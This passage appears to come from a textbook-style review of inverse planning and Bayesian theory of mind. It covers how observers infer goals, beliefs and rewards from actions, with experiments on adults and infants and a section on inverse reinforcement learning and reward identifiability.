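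The comparison used the overlap between two sets of probabilities, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no word in common. A correlation would have overstated the agreement, since any two observers agree on the hundreds of words that neither has thought of. The combined model overlapped with people by 0.35, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for guessing alone. Two halves of the participants overlapped with each other by only 0.44, so no model could be expected to get near 1.

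These differences are modest, but scenarios designed to separate the models give more informative evidence. When a move made an obvious completion irrational, people and the combined model were considerably more accurate than guessing alone. When early moves suggested the wrong word, people held on to it for longer than exact inference would. The combined model fitted best when it tracked only two candidates at a time.

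The model also fit substantially worse when its prior used word frequencies from ordinary text than when it used a flattened version of them, so people seem to expect a wider range of words in a word game than in everyday language. The prior still covered only words from a dictionary, so it gave no probability to goals such as spelling a surname.

Robots that help people have the same difficulty, as the ingredients in one kitchen can make too many dishes to list. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* that most earlier work on such robots assumed a fixed set of goals. Their system asks a language model for dishes that fit what the person has said and done, and adds or removes candidates as cooking goes on. It made significantly fewer mistakes than systems that relied on speech or actions alone. However,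 the language model also judges how well each dish fits, so a dish can score well without the system calculating whether someone making it would have acted that way.

### When nothing on the list fits

However long the list is, the right goal may be missing, and the posterior alone does not show this. Suppose the actor on the line is pacing up and down while it waits for a friend, and steps east, west and east. At β = 1, the fixed-goal model gives A a probability of 0.88. The problem shows up in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the average probability of the steps across the listed goals. Here it is 0.05, and both goals give the steps a lower probability than the 0.125 they would have if the actor chose between the two directions at random.

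*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from a person's corrections. If a correction looks irrational under every objective the robot can represent, the robot learns less from it. This reduced unintended learning when people's corrections had nothing to do with those objectives, but the method cannot identify the missing objective.

A richer list of goals can make it harder to notice that the true goal is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that an expressive set of hypotheses may nearly always contain one that fits the behaviour tolerably well, so the observer mistakes the effect of the missing goal for slight noise. Only more varied behaviour is likely to reveal the omission. Even when no goal on the list fits well, the reason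 could be either that the true goal is missing or that the observer has the wrong model of how the person chooses.

The observer may also have misunderstood the surroundings. Inverse planning can already handle simple cases of this, such as when one-year-olds see an agent jump and infer a barrier that is out of view. An observer who knows about obstacles can put "there is a wall behind the screen" on the list alongside the possible goals.

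In *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, Uchiyama (2026) considers environments that work in ways the observer has never encountered. For example, someone who doesn't know that postal services exist might see a person push an envelope through a slot in a metal box. No familiar goal would explain the action, and considering more of the person's possible beliefs wouldn't help. Uchiyama proposes that failing to find a goal can itself prompt people to look for a hidden link between actions and outcomes, an ability he calls *theory of environment*.

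On this account, the observer imagines what the box might do and then has to try things out, because thinking harder about the other person would not show which guess is right. Copying the action takes less effort, but someone who only copies it may learn to put envelopes in boxes without finding out that letters can reach other towns. Uchiyama suggests that the search for hidden mechanisms encourages people to explore new movements and skills, and so helps explain human inventiveness.

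No experiment has tested the proposal yet, and it gives no way for an observer to recognise the right kind of failure. Someone pushing paper into a box may be confused, playing a game or hiding something, and each of these could look just as inexplicable at first. Seeing the behaviour repeated would help narrow down the explanation. If many people who don't know one another bring envelopes to the same box, it becomes much more likely that the box is useful than that they all share the same confusion.

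## Inferring what the actor sees and believes

An actor can also be wrong about its surroundings. Someone who goes to the fridge for milk that ran out yesterday is acting sensibly if she thinks there is some left. An observer who assumes she knows the milk is gone will struggle to explain the trip.

The student who walks past the Korean food truck, finds the Lebanese truck behind the building and comes back poses the same problem. An MDP can't represent his false belief, so an observer who uses one could at best suppose that he wanted Lebanese food and changed his mind just as he reached the truck. Adding the Mexican truck to the list of goals doesn't help, because it isn't on campus and a planner can't find a route to it. The observer needs a hypothesis about what the student thought was behind the building.

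*Bayesian theory of mind* (BToM) is a form of inverse planning that infers an actor's desires, beliefs and percepts (what it takes in through its senses) together. Psychologists call the ability to explain behaviour by mental states "theory of mind".

### Three links from the scene to the action

In the BToM model that Baker and colleagues published in 2017, three links connect the scene to what the student does.

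The model first computes which parts of the campus the student can see from where he stands. It assumes that he sees everything in his line of sight, in all directions. An earlier version, which Baker and colleagues tested in 2011, allowed a small chance that he would miss something in plain view.

The second link is belief updating. The student's belief gives a probability to each possible arrangement of the trucks, and he revises it by Bayes' rule:

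new b(y) ∝ P(o | x, y) × old b(y)

Here y is an arrangement, x is the actor's position, o is what he sees, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If he starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the Lebanese truck is behind the building, his estimate rises to 100% when he sees it there.

The third link is planning. Given his current belief, the student weighs how much he would enjoy each lunch against a small penalty for every step, and the softmax rule turns the results into probabilities. If the building had a window nearer than the corner, the model would sometimes predict that he goes to look through it first, even though the model includes no separate goal of gathering information.

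For a single action, the observer multiplies the three links by the prior:

P(b₀, b₁, u, o, s | a) ∝ P(o | s) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(a | b₁, u) × P(b₀, u, s)

Here b₀ and b₁ are the student's beliefs before and after he looks, u is his utility function, s is the situation and a is his action. For a longer walk, the observer repeats the calculation at each step, letting the beliefs change but keeping the tastes fixed. To find the probability that the student likes Mexican food, for example, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which he has that taste.

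### The walk, frame by frame

When the student leaves his office, the observer knows what he can see but nothing about his tastes. If he went straight to the Korean truck, the observer could conclude that he probably likes it best, but would learn little about how he ranks the other two.

Instead he walks past it, which leaves two likely explanations. Either he wants Mexican food and expects the Mexican truck, or he wants Lebanese food and expects the Lebanese one.

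Behind the building he sees the Lebanese truck and pauses. When the animation stopped here, both viewers and the model treated the pause as weak evidence that he had hoped for something else. If the spot was empty, the pause did not favour either truck, because he would have been disappointed whichever one he wanted.

Then he turns back, which makes the Lebanese explanation improbable. The observer has inferred a false belief from a change of direction.

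### One walk, many pairs of beliefs and desires

The walk is much less informative about how *strong* the belief and the desire were. Suppose the detour costs the student 10 extra steps whatever he finds, and he has no interest in Lebanese food. He thinks there is a probability p that the Mexican truck is there, and a Mexican lunch is worth d more to him than a Korean one. His expected gain from looking is:

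p × d − 10

A 20% chance of a lunch worth 60 more gives a gain of 2, and so does a 40% chance of a lunch worth 30 more. The two explanations make the detour equally probable for any β, so watching it more carefully cannot show which is correct. This is the same problem as with Harold and the locked library.

The observer can still rule out many pairs. The table gives the posterior probabilities of the nine pairs at β = 1 after the student goes to look. Each pair had a prior of 0.11.

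| Extra value of a Mexican lunch | He gave it a 20% chance | He gave it a 50% chance | He gave it an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The estimates of the student's belief and desire are now coupled, so new evidence about one changes the other. Suppose that on another day he can see both trucks and chooses the Korean one, with the Mexican one 20 steps farther away. If his tastes are the same, a Mexican lunch is almost certainly worth only 10 more to him than a Korean one. With that preference, he probably wouldn't have gone to look for the Mexican truck on the first day unless he was fairly sure of finding it. The probability that he gave it an 80% chance of being there therefore rises from 0.42 to 0.94.

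A choice made in full view of the options is useful because it depends almost entirely on things other than beliefs about where the options are. The observer can also use a prior to decide between competing explanations, for instance if the Mexican truck comes nearly every day and the student knows it. Or it may learn the student's tastes because he has said what he likes.

### How closely people agree with the model

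In the first of their 2017 experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a student looking for lunch. The 73 scenarios differed in the buildings, the starting point, the route and the trucks present. People rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot.

The researchers compared BToM with three alternatives. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and another assumed that walking took him no effort. The third was a motion heuristic, which converted movement towards or away from each truck directly into ratings, using ten weights fitted to people's answers. The table gives cross-validated correlations with people's average judgments.

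| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| No action costs | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model without false beliefs unsurprisingly fails to predict judgments about them. The model that ignores the effort of walking fails because an observer needs to know how much effort an action takes to infer the belief behind it. If walking takes no effort, looking behind the building is worthwhile however small the chance of a better lunch, so the trip reveals almost nothing about what the student expected.

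The heuristic, which does not model minds, matched BToM in predicting belief ratings. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions were poorly calibrated. They covered too narrow a range and mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation inside each. The heuristic also did worst on desires. These points are a fair defence of BToM as a single account of both kinds of judgment, but the belief ratings alone give little reason to prefer it.

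The correlation of 0.91 for desires largely reflects how well BToM predicted 21 average ratings, one for each of three trucks in each of seven types of scenario. One type, for example, is "checks the far spot and comes back". Within a type, BToM's predictions for the individual scenarios, of which there were 73 in all, had a partial correlation of only 0.07 with people's desire ratings, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Baker and colleagues point out that these ratings hardly varied within a type, so there was little for the model to predict. People's belief ratings varied more with the details of the scene, as the model predicted, and the partial correlation for beliefs was 0.28.

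The 2017 results do not seem to be independent of the 2011 ones either. The earlier paper describes the same design, number of participants and 78 original trials, and reports correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. Its analysis left out the unfinished walks, which had confused many participants. The 2017 analysis included them but dropped five trials in which the student took a needlessly long way round the building, which no belief or desire could justify. Those trials had produced most of the model's largest errors in 2011, so the 2017 figures apply only to actors who behave sensibly.

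In both analyses, people's judgments about beliefs were harder to predict than their judgments about desires. Baker and colleagues suggest that actions often directly show what someone wants. When a thirsty person reaches for a glass, the movement shows what she wants more directly than what she thinks is in the glass.

Baker and colleagues claim to describe *what* people compute, a set of conclusions in which beliefs and desires constrain each other, but not *how* they compute it. People need not consider every combination of beliefs and desires at once, as the researchers' program does. They might start with no opinion about the student's beliefs, work out his tastes from the whole walk, and then use those tastes to infer what he had expected. Some shortcut is probably necessary outside small examples. *MindZero* (2026), which presents a language model trained to infer mental states, notes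 that the exact calculation can be intractable when there are unlimited hypotheses and each requires planning.

### Learning about the world by watching someone search

An observer that knows what the actor wants can use the actor's behaviour to learn about things that only the actor can see. Baker and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, with 176 participants and 19 scenarios. Three food carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, stood to the north, west and east. Participants saw only the actor's path and had to judge where each cart was. They knew that the actor liked Afghani food best and Colombian least, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed.

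In one scenario, the actor sees the north cart, goes to look at the west cart, then returns to the north cart to eat. The north cart can't be the Afghani one, because he would have stopped there if it was open and had no reason to return if it was closed. It can't be the Colombian one either, because he would have checked the east before settling for his least favourite, so it must be the Burmese one. He stopped looking for anything better after seeing only the west cart, so that must be the Afghani cart, and it must be closed. The Colombian cart is therefore in the east, where he never looked. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and BToM gave it the highest probability.

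A longer search can be less informative. If the actor looks north, west and east before going back to the west, he may have settled for Burmese food after finding the Afghani cart closed in the east, or for Colombian food because both of the others were closed. People were less certain in this case, as the model predicted.

Across all scenarios, BToM's correlation with people's judgments was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model without false beliefs, 0.46 for the model without costs and 0.61 for the motion heuristic. The heuristic needed a new set of 48 weights for this task, and it reached only 0.66 even when the researchers fitted them to every scenario at once. This is stronger evidence for BToM than the belief ratings in the first experiment, because Baker and colleagues had not designed the model for this task and movement alone was a poor guide to the answer.

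Watching someone takes time, though, and searching alone may be quicker. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* tests how people choose between the two in a treasure-hunt game. To get past a coloured barrier, a player needs an amulet that only one wizard of that colour has. Participants didn't know which wizard had it, but they knew that the other player knew. On each turn they could watch the other player take a step, for a small penalty, or take a step themselves, for a larger one.

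The model in the study estimates the other player's goal, predicts how much that player's next moves would reveal, and weighs this benefit against the downside of exploring. Over 54 versions of the game, its predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they did. On one map, people watched for about three steps, until the other player turned towards a particular wizard. When the researchers added two more wizards, the turn no longer showed which one the player was heading for, and people watched for seven steps. People stopped early if the other player seemed to be after a treasure that didn't require the amulet they themselves needed.

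People watched slightly longer than the model did, perhaps because they allowed for the chance that the other player's last step was a mistake. The game made the inference easier by guaranteeing that the other player was fully informed. If that player had been searching too, its path might have shown only where it hoped to find the amulet.

### When something in view goes unnoticed

The perception link in BToM treats anything in the actor's line of sight as seen, apart from a small chance of a lapse in the 2011 version. But people daydream, fall asleep and overlook things. *Integrating Experience into Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Berke and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) adds a separate variable for what the actor experienced, and infers it along with the actor's desires and beliefs.

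In one example, a friend heads the wrong way for the vegetables in a supermarket that rearranged its aisles during the pandemic. She probably hasn't been there since. If so, she is also likely to be wrong about where the meat and flowers are, although she hasn't gone looking for either. A single missed experience can explain several false beliefs, so evidence for one is evidence for the rest.

In their first experiment, 120 people watched videos in which Alice sits in a room while objects move between boxes, and falls asleep at some point. In one video, a toy truck moves, then a teapot. Alice wakes and goes to the box where the teapot used to be. She probably wants the teapot and fell asleep before it moved, but she may or may not have seen the truck move. An observer should therefore be fairly sure where she thinks the teapot is, but unsure where she thinks the truck is.

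The model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.99, compared with 0.78 for an alternative that tracked only how long each object had spent in each box. The model's correlation was so high partly because the task was tightly constrained. Alice could fall asleep at only three points, and participants had to pass a test on the rules before they began. The experiment shows that people can reason about missed experiences when they know one has occurred, but it provides less evidence about whether they would suspect one unprompted.

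### Judging what people say about beliefs

People often say what they think someone else believes, as in "she thinks the shop is open". *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses BToM to explain how listeners decide whether such a sentence is plausible. In the experiment, 100 people watched a player collect keys from closed boxes, unlock doors and head for one of four gems. They rated sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1."

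A language model translates each sentence into logic. Inverse planning then assigns a probability to every combination of the player's goal and the boxes' contents, and the sentence's score depends on the combinations that make it true. If the player needs a blue key and walks straight past box 1, it becomes very unlikely that he believes the box contains one. Across 18 scenarios, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. A version that assumed the player always moved closer to the gem, without planning to fetch keys, had a correlation of only 0.04.

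People did depart from ordinary Bayesian reasoning in one respect. If a red key is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, the claim that it is in box 1 or box 2 starts with a probability of two-thirds. Participants instead seemed to start every sentence at even odds, so the score that fitted best was:

P(actions | sentence true) / (P(actions | sentence true) + P(actions | sentence false))

A version that kept the different starting probabilities had a correlation of 0.86. Ying and colleagues suggest that people will say someone believes something only if they have evidence for it. The rating scale may have encouraged this, since its midpoint was labelled "Equally Likely to be True or False", a natural answer for anyone with no evidence.

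The player in this study knew what was in every box, so he could not have false or uncertain beliefs. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction and uses probability thresholds to define words about belief. A player thinks a key *might* be in a box if he gives that a probability of at least 0.20, *believes* it is there at 0.75 or above, and thinks it *must* be there at 0.95 or above. He *knows* it is there if he believes it is and is right.

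In 20 new scenarios, this model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.10 for a version with a fully informed player. The exact thresholds for "believes" and "must" are less informative than they seem, because the model builds each initial belief from three equal units of probability to keep the calculation manageable. A player can therefore start by giving a box a probability of two-thirds or 1 but nothing in between, so both words initially require complete certainty.

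The model is better at tracking how a judgment should change as the player moves. In one scenario, he walks away from box 3, and both people and the model favour the claim that he believes it is empty. When he finds box 2 empty and heads back towards box 3, their confidence in that claim falls. It falls less for the claim that he *initially* believed box 3 was empty, since he may have been sure of that at first, or may only have thought box 2 was a better place to look.

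## Inferring how much an outcome is worth to the actor

When an actor can see all its options, its choice suggests which one it prefers but not by how much. Someone who takes coffee when tea is just as close may love coffee or may barely care. If she walks past the tea to reach the coffee, the observer learns more about the strength of her preference, because she walked farther to get it.

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people reason about one another in this way from early childhood. On their account, observers assume that others choose the plan with the highest utility:

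utility = reward − cost

The reward is what the outcome is worth to the actor, and the cost is the effort, time or attention needed to get it. The observer works backwards from a choice to the rewards and costs that would explain it. The calculus is called "naïve" because it describes what people assume about each other's decisions rather than how they actually decide. Economists have found many cases in which people don't maximise utility, but assuming that they do can still be a useful guide to everyday behaviour.

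### What effort and refusal reveal

Suppose Ana can have tea from the counter or walk three steps further for coffee, and each step lowers her utility by 1. She walks to the coffee. If she always picks the better option, her walk sets a lower bound on her preference: coffee must be worth at least 3 more to her than tea. The next day the coffee is six steps further than the tea, and she takes the tea. Declining the longer walk sets an upper bound of 6 on how much more coffee is worth to her.

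Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that a demanding action is good evidence of a high reward, while an actor might take an easy one for almost any reward. A refusal reveals more when the action is easy. If Ana wouldn't take one step for coffee, she hardly prefers it, but she could refuse to walk a mile for it and still like it a great deal.

If Ana sometimes makes mistakes, the bounds hold only with some probability. The table assumes the softmax choice rule with β = 1 and equal priors on four possible values for how much more coffee is worth to her than tea. The last two rows repeat the calculation for an actor who minds walking half as much.

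| Cost per step | What the observer has seen | Worth 1 more | Worth 3 more | Worth 5 more | Worth 7 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks three extra steps | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Then declines to walk six | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | Walks three extra steps | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | Then declines to walk six | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

If walking takes Ana less effort, her trip to the coffee is weaker evidence that she likes it, and her refusal is stronger evidence that she doesn't like it much. The most probable value falls from 5 to 3, although she did the same things. An observer who doesn't know how much effort walking takes her can conclude only that coffee is worth the effort of roughly three to six steps to her.

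### Children's inferences about costs and preferences

Five-year-olds can use costs to infer preferences and preferences to infer costs. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally close, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Children said the puppet preferred crackers even though it had chosen each treat once, so they were not simply counting its choices.

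In another experiment, one puppet preferred crackers to cookies and a second liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb. The other puppet had no reason to climb, so its choice gave no evidence about whether it could.

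Searching for something can also take effort. When 20-month-olds see someone pick three toy frogs out of a box in which ducks outnumber frogs, they conclude that she prefers frogs. They don't conclude this if most of the toys are frogs. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues explain that a person with no preference would take whatever was easiest to reach, which would usually be the more common toy.

Actors choose based on the reward they *expect*, which may differ from the one they get. Four-year-olds watched two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one puppet said "yuck". The children correctly identified that puppet as the one that had never seen the fruits before. Similarly, a long walk to a new restaurant shows how good someone thought the food would be, but she may not go back if it disappoints her.

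### Do infants expect agents to keep costs down?

To infer value from effort, an observer has to expect that agents won't make an effort for nothing. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) tested for this expectation in three experiments with twenty infants each. The experiments measured how long infants watched animations, since infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them.

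In the first experiment, a ball jumped over barriers of different heights to reach a cone, always clearing them by the same margin. Then a much lower barrier appeared. Infants looked for an average of 16.2 seconds when the ball jumped unnecessarily high, and 11.4 seconds when it made a low jump. The high jump was more familiar, because the infants had already seen jumps of that height. Both jumps were curved, so an expectation that agents move in straight lines can't explain the difference.

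In the second experiment, the barriers stood beyond the cone, out of the ball's way, and infants showed no reliable preference for either jump. The infants were therefore not just drawn to higher jumps. In the third, infants first watched the ball make these pointless jumps, then saw a barrier block its path for the first time. They again looked longer at the high jump, for 12.5 seconds compared with 10.2 for the low one. Since the ball had never acted efficiently before, they couldn't have learned to expect efficiency by watching it.

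The evidence has some weak points. The difference between the first two experiments was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when Liu and Spelke left out one unusual infant. They also note that infants may have been comparing path lengths, with no broader idea of cost. The ball had only one goal, so the experiments could not show whether infants connect effort with value.

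### Ten-month-olds and the value of a goal

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested that connection with 80 infants. A character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but turned back at a medium barrier. For a second target, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a high one. As in Ana's case, these choices put bounds on each target's value. The first was worth the effort of jumping the low barrier but not the medium one, and the second was worth the effort of jumping the medium barrier but not the high one. The character reached each target equally often, so the infants could not infer its preference from the number of visits.

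Infants then saw the character choose between the two targets on level ground, both at the same distance. They looked longer when it chose the target it had made less effort to reach. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with other obstacles.

| Obstacle | Infants | Seconds looking when it chose the less valued target | Seconds looking when it chose the more valued target |
|---|---|---|---|
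| Barriers of different heights | 24 | 28.4 | 21.8 |
| Ramps of different slopes | 24 | 30.9 | 27.1 |
| Gaps of different widths | 32 | 23.1 | 17.5 |

The first experiment didn't show whether infants were responding to effort or to the length and speed of the jumps. The ramps controlled for distance and speed, but the character still had to climb higher for the target it valued more. The gaps removed this difference in height. No single physical feature explains all three results, which is the best evidence that infants were using a more general idea of cost.

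Each result is modest on its own, with a confidence interval that comes close to zero, but the effect across all 80 infants is much clearer. The experiments also show only that infants rank the targets, not that infants have any sense of *how much* more the character wants one than the other.

The gaps may have seemed dangerous as well as tiring, because infants had first watched a ball roll into each gap and shatter. Liu and colleagues left open whether infants treat risk as a drawback of an action. *Dangerous Ground* describes three later experiments with one-year-olds that varied how far an agent could fall. The infants looked longer when the agent chose a more dangerous action over a safer one. They also used the danger an agent had faced to infer how much it valued its goal. The agent never fell, so infants must have been sensitive to what could have gone wrong.

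### How adults interpret a choice

Adults often have to estimate costs and rewards together. In one of Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses a map with two kinds of terrain and can collect either of two packages on the way. From a single path, their model infers that one terrain is easier to cross and that one package is worth more. A separate paper with the same main title, *The naïve utility calculus*, reports that joint inference of costs and rewards fits adults' judgments better than inferring a goal alone. This comparison is not very demanding, since a model that considers only goals provides little information about how strongly an agent wants them.

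Choices between bundles are also harder to interpret, because an observer has to work out which item the actor wanted. Someone who chooses a bag with sweet X and three others over a bag with a single sweet may not care about X at all, but if she chooses X alone over a bag of four others, she probably likes X very much.

In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked 85 students to rank 47 choices of this kind by how strongly each suggested a preference for X. For about half of the students, the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, and these students ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a tolerance for X. The model adds up the utilities of the items in each option, applies the softmax rule with β = 1, and gives every item the same prior. Its rankings correlated with the students' average rankings at 0.98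 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks, although the researchers fitted no parameters to their answers.

Jern and colleagues also show why the observer needs all of Bayes' rule. In a simplified example, each sweet has a utility of 1 or 2. An observer initially thinks there is a probability of 0.62 that X is worth at least as much to someone as sweets A and B. This rises to 0.73 if she chooses X over A, and to 0.77 if she chooses X over both A and B. Someone who likes X best is less likely to choose it when B is also available, because there are more ways to make a mistake. But adding B reduces the probability of choosing X by a larger proportion for someone who prefers another sweet, so choosing X over both is better evidence. A model that ranked choices only by how likely they were for someone who liked X best had a correlation of −0.51 with the students' rankings for sweets.

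Jern and colleagues' results for shocks were less convincing for individual students. For 21 of 39 students, a rule based on a single feature, such as the number of shocks in the chosen option, fitted better than inverse decision-making. These rules had an advantage, because the best feature differed between students and the researchers selected it after seeing the answers. Still, the high correlation for the average ranking does not show that most of the students used inverse decision-making.

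Another experiment tested whether people assume that others choose perfectly. If so, they should learn nothing new from seeing someone repeat a choice. The 30 participants judged repeated choices to be stronger evidence of a preference than a single choice, as the softmax rule predicts.

The softmax rule can mislead an observer when options are nearly identical. Jern and colleagues give the example of a commuter who can drive or take a red bus. If the two are equally good, the rule gives driving a probability of one half. Adding an otherwise identical blue bus reduces this to one third, even though the commuter presumably doesn't care about the colour. An observer using the rule would then wrongly treat driving as a sign of a stronger preference than before.

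### Recovering a whole reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the same problem on a larger scale, because a reward function assigns a number to every state or action. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) start with an MDP whose rewards are unknown, a record of what the actor did in each state, and a prior over reward functions. The observer calculates the likelihood of each candidate reward function as it would for a goal, by solving the MDP with those rewards and multiplying the softmax probabilities of the observed actions.

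The output is a posterior over reward functions, so the observer can see how uncertain the answer is. A program that must act on this posterior, and won't learn more about the rewards, can plan with the average reward function. This works because a plan's expected total reward is the same whether the program averages the reward functions first or calculates the plan's total under each one and then averages the totals.

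Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each path by its features, such as how many miles of motorway it includes. They applied the method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path is:

P(path | w) = exp(w · f(path)) / Σ exp(w · f(path′))

Here f(path) lists the total of each feature along the path, w gives each feature a weight, and w · f(path) is the weighted sum of those totals. The sum in the denominator runs over all the paths the actor could have taken. The method looks for the weights that make the observed paths most probable. With these weights, the predicted paths have the same average feature totals as the observed ones. For example, if drivers cover an average of six miles of motorway per trip, the model also predicts an average of six miles.

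Ana's coffee shows what the method can and can't recover. Suppose that she walks the three extra steps on 7 mornings out of 10. Let r be the weight on having coffee instead of tea, and c the penalty for each step. To give coffee a probability of 0.7, the weights must satisfy:

r − 3c = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

This is true if r = 3.85 and c = 1, but also if r = 6.85 and c = 2, or if r = 0.85 and c = 0. Watching her for another hundred mornings would give a more accurate estimate of r − 3c but would not determine r and c individually. Bayesian IRL would show this as a posterior spread along a line of combinations that fit equally well, with only the prior favouring some over others. Maximum-entropy IRL, in its basic form, returns one set of weights and doesn't show that others fit just as well.

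### Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

The problem remains even if the observer knows exactly how the actor chooses. If the actor never makes a mistake, any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for every state and action, because all plans are then equally good. The same is true of any other constant reward if all plans last equally long.

An observer who assumes some noise in the actor's choices can rule out zero reward as an explanation, because the softmax rule would then predict random choices. An actor choosing at random between east and west has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going east ten times in a row, so a reward function that favours going east soon becomes much more probable if the actor keeps going east.

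But noise doesn't help with every kind of ambiguity. The earlier actor on the line wants to reach goal A, three steps to the east, and loses 1 for every step. A second actor loses nothing for a step east and 2 for a step west, and also stops at A. For the first actor, stepping east is worth −3 and stepping west is worth −5. For the second, the values are 0 and −2. The difference is 2 in both cases, so at β = 1 each actor steps east with probability 0.881. The two actors behave identically from every square on the way to A, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching them on this line.

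This is an example of *reward shaping*, which assigns each state a number and gives the actor a bonus equal to the change in that number whenever it moves. The bonus is negative if the number falls. In the example, the number is minus the distance to A. An actor who steps forward and back gains 1 and then loses it, so the total bonus for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends. If all journeys end at states with the same number, the bonuses change the value of every action in a state by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

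An observer can also infer little from behaviour about the value of situations the actor avoids. If someone never touches a hot stove, the observer can infer that touching it isn't worth the effort to her, but not whether she would find it dull or agonising. Declining an option sets an upper bound on its value but no lower bound. If the actor has never had the option, its behaviour sets neither bound.

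### Narrowing the possibilities

Observing the actor in several environments can distinguish explanations that look identical in one. Suppose that when the coffee is six steps further away, Ana fetches it on 2 mornings out of 10. This gives a second equation, r − 6c = −1.39, and only r = 3.08 and c = 0.74 satisfy both. Coffee is then worth about four steps to her. Moving A to the west also distinguishes the two actors on the line, because the first turns round while the second has no reason to stop taking free steps east.

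An observer who can arrange the environment can learn faster by choosing situations in which the remaining explanations predict different behaviour. If Ana never makes mistakes and coffee is worth between 3 and 6 steps to her, the most useful test is to put the coffee 4.5 steps further away than the tea. Her choice will halve the range, and five such tests will reduce it from 3 steps to less than 0.1. If she does make mistakes, the observer will have to repeat the tests.

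Telling some explanations apart requires a more unusual test. Someone who enjoys getting closer to A may behave just like someone who only wants to be there, even when A moves. But if both know that A will close before they can arrive, only the person who enjoys getting closer still has a reason to set off.

When tests aren't possible, the observer must rely on a prior. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people normally assume that actions take effort and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations only when that assumption fails. Most observers would therefore think that the actor on the line wants to reach A, not that it finds walking east effortless and walking west tiring. The assumption is sensible, but if two reward functions make all the observed behaviour equally probable, the odds between them remain the same as in the prior.

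Even with good tests, choices show only how an actor trades one thing against another. The observer may discover that Ana will walk up to four steps for coffee and her colleague Ben up to eight, but Ben doesn't necessarily enjoy coffee more, since he may find walking easier. To compare how much they enjoy coffee, the observer needs to know how hard each of them finds walking.

These limits apply even when the observer knows the choice rule. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016) that people also have false beliefs, plan badly and change their priorities over time. An observer who is unsure how someone chooses therefore has even more explanations to consider.

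## Computing the inference when there are too many possibilities

The observer has to solve a planning problem for each possible goal, and often for each belief the actor might hold as well. The mazes and campuses in the earlier experiments were small enough for a computer to try every combination, but in larger settings there are soon too many to try.

Suppose an actor wants to stack all of a set of lettered blocks into one tower in a particular order. The table shows the number of possible goals and the number of possible states, where a state is any arrangement of the blocks into towers.

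| Blocks | Possible goals | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 6 | 720 | 4,051 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 58,941,091 |

Value iteration updates every state on every pass and requires a separate run for each goal. With ten blocks, one pass for each goal takes about 200 trillion updates in total.

An observer can do much less computation by searching only from the states the actor visits. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* gives the number of search steps as the number of goals, times the steps allowed for each plan, times the number of actions observed. With 800 possible words as goals, 100 steps per plan and 10 actions, the total is at most 800,000 steps. This total no longer depends directly on the number of states, but it still rises with the number of goals.

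The possibilities that a belief must cover multiply in the same way. If each of 10 objects could be in any of 10 places, there are 10 billion possible arrangements, and a full belief gives a probability to each. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) instead stores a separate set of probabilities for each object's location, so it needs only 100 numbers. However, separate probabilities can't represent the belief of someone who knows that her keys are with her wallet but has no idea where either is.

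### Planning twice for each goal

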